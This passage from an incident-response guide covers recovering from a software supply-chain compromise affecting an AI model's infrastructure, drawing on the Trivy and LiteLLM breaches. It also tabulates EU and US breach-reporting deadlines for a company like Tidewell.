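6. *Restore the service.* The rebuilt assistant should start with new keys, the security fix and narrower access than before. Staff should test its answers, then watch closely for the same signals, since an intruder who has lost access may try to return.
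7. *Notify those affected.* Staff can give a full account only after the investigation, but they should start drafting notices during the first step because some legal deadlines are only hours away.

If someone is already spending money with a stolen key, staff should cancel it without waiting to finish copying the evidence, because cancelling it from another machine doesn't erase anything on the compromised one.

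NIST notes that some intrusions by highly sophisticated attackers may require replacing the hardware as well. Tidewell rarely needs to replace hardware after an ordinary mining attack, but it should rebuild every machine that the compromised framework could control. Checking only the machine that raised the alert could leave the intruder on the others.

### Why a patch does not end an incident

Attackers can still use the keys they copied after a patch closes their original way in. The best evidence comes from Trivy, the security scanner whose compromise led to the theft of LiteLLM's publishing token. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) reports that attackers took a privileged token from Trivy's build system in late February. On 1 March, the Trivy team disclosed the break-in and replaced its credentials, but it missed some.

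On 19 March, the attackers used credentials that still worked to publish malicious versions of Trivy. The team contained that attack after about three hours. Three days later, the attackers published two more malicious container images and made some of Aqua's internal code public.

Aqua gave another possible reason for the failure. Trend Micro quotes its statement that the replacement "wasn't atomic", meaning that it didn't happen all at once, so the attackers may have seen the new tokens. A complete list of credentials prevents keys from being missed, and cancelling the old credentials before issuing new ones helps prevent attackers from intercepting the replacements. Programs will stop working until they receive the new credentials, but that interruption is worth accepting after a break-in.

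Accounts and login keys that an intruder has added also remain after a patch. So do malicious packages, because removing a release from PyPI doesn't remove it from the machines and container images that already have it. The malicious Trivy program installed a lasting backdoor on developers' computers but not on GitHub's build machines, so a company that searched only its build machines would have missed the backdoor.

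The stolen credentials may also belong to systems other than the compromised product. According to Hartman, attackers reportedly got into Mercor, the start-up that confirmed a breach through LiteLLM, with a stolen credential for its private network. If so, upgrading LiteLLM would not have stopped that login.

### How LiteLLM recovered in March

LiteLLM's account of its recovery follows much of the order above. Dholakia and Jaff report that within three days the company had deleted or replaced every affected key and others close to them. It also replaced maintainers' accounts, removed about 6,000 old branches (separate lines of work on the code) and stopped publishing. It hired Google's Mandiant to investigate and Veria Labs to review the application.

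LiteLLM then had to find out whether earlier releases were safe. It hashed each file, searched it for known traces of the attack and compared it with the public source code. LiteLLM says it checked every release from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6 and found no tampering. But its published list of PyPI packages starts at 1.81.3, so people with older packages have less to check against.

The comparison with source code would be much weaker against someone who had altered the source too, which the March attackers had not.

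LiteLLM rebuilt its release system before publishing again. Dholakia says in *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* that testing and publishing now use separate code repositories, which makes it harder for an attacker who gets into one to reach the credentials in the other. Version 1.83.0 came out on 30 March, six days after the attack.

The October attack began with a key that nobody had revoked. It showed that a thorough recovery doesn't protect against a later exposure. Tidewell should therefore keep a list of exposed credentials, make one person responsible for each, and close an entry only after a harmless request with the old credential has failed.

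Companies that installed the March packages also had to recover. Comet, which makes tools for AI developers, began with a full audit of its build pipelines. It considered these the most exposed systems because they install packages for every build and often hold a company's most powerful credentials.

### Reporting duties in December 2026

NIST sets no reporting deadlines. It tells organisations to follow the laws for their sector and location, and notes that these laws change often. The following are the main duties for a company like Tidewell and for the developers of the most powerful models.

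| Rule | Who must report | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR | Organisations that decide how to use personal data | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours to the regulator; without undue delay to people at high risk |
| EU: Digital Operational Resilience Act | Most insurers, banks and other financial companies | A major IT incident | 4 hours after classifying it as major, and at most 24 hours after learning of it |
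| EU: Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected products sold in the EU | An actively exploited flaw, or a severe incident affecting a product's security | 24 hours for a warning; 72 hours for a fuller notice |
| EU: AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | A serious incident | Without undue delay |
| US: state breach laws | Businesses that hold residents' personal data | Varies by state | 30 days to affected people in California and New York |
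| US: New York financial regulator | Insurers and other financial companies licensed there | A serious cybersecurity incident | 72 hours; 24 hours after paying a ransom |
| US: securities rules | Companies listed on the stock market | A cybersecurity incident that matters to investors | Four business days after deciding that it does |
| US: California's SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models | A critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

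The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty began on 11 September 2026. It could apply to Tidewell if an intruder used the company's registry key to add malware to the claims-filing program that customers install.

The AI Act also requires providers of *high-risk* systems to report serious incidents, usually within 15 days. In 2026, the EU agreed to postpone the Act's main rules for most of these systems until December 2027. Tidewell's assistant probably wouldn't count as high-risk anyway, because the Act's insurance entry covers pricing and risk assessment for life and health policies.

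The EU's voluntary code of practice for providers of the most capable general-purpose models is more specific than the Act. It gives them five days to first report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights. Under SB 53, weight theft counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour limit.

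The United States has no single federal law covering every breach of personal data or every AI incident. A 2022 law gives critical infrastructure companies 72 hours to report an incident, but the duty depends on a final rule from CISA. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR's reporting limit from 72 hours to 96 and requiring reports to regulators only for high-risk breaches. Companies should keep to 72 hours unless that change takes effect.

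These duties depend mostly on the data and the company, not on whether the compromised software uses AI. If a thief copied Tidewell's adapter, the AI rules in the table would not require a report, but the GDPR might if the adapter had memorised details about claimants.

Weekends count towards the GDPR's 72 hours. If Tidewell learned at 6 p.m. on a Friday that someone had copied claimants' records, its GDPR deadline would be 6 p.m. on Monday. If the incident also counted as major under the EU's financial rules, the 24-hour limit for the first notice would fall on Saturday. An insurer like Tidewell could usually file that notice by noon on the next working day instead, but banks and some other financial companies don't get this extra time. Staff should know in advance which regulators to contact and who can approve a notice outside office hours.

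Tidewell should also warn people it has no legal duty to tell, such as brokers who loaded a tampered adapter. A useful notice gives the affected versions and times, the credentials to replace and a way to check for the malware, and it separates confirmed facts from assumptions. After the October attack, LiteLLM found that some of its early updates were wrong. It left them in place, marked them as incomplete and linked them to a corrected account, so customers could see whether they had acted on outdated advice.
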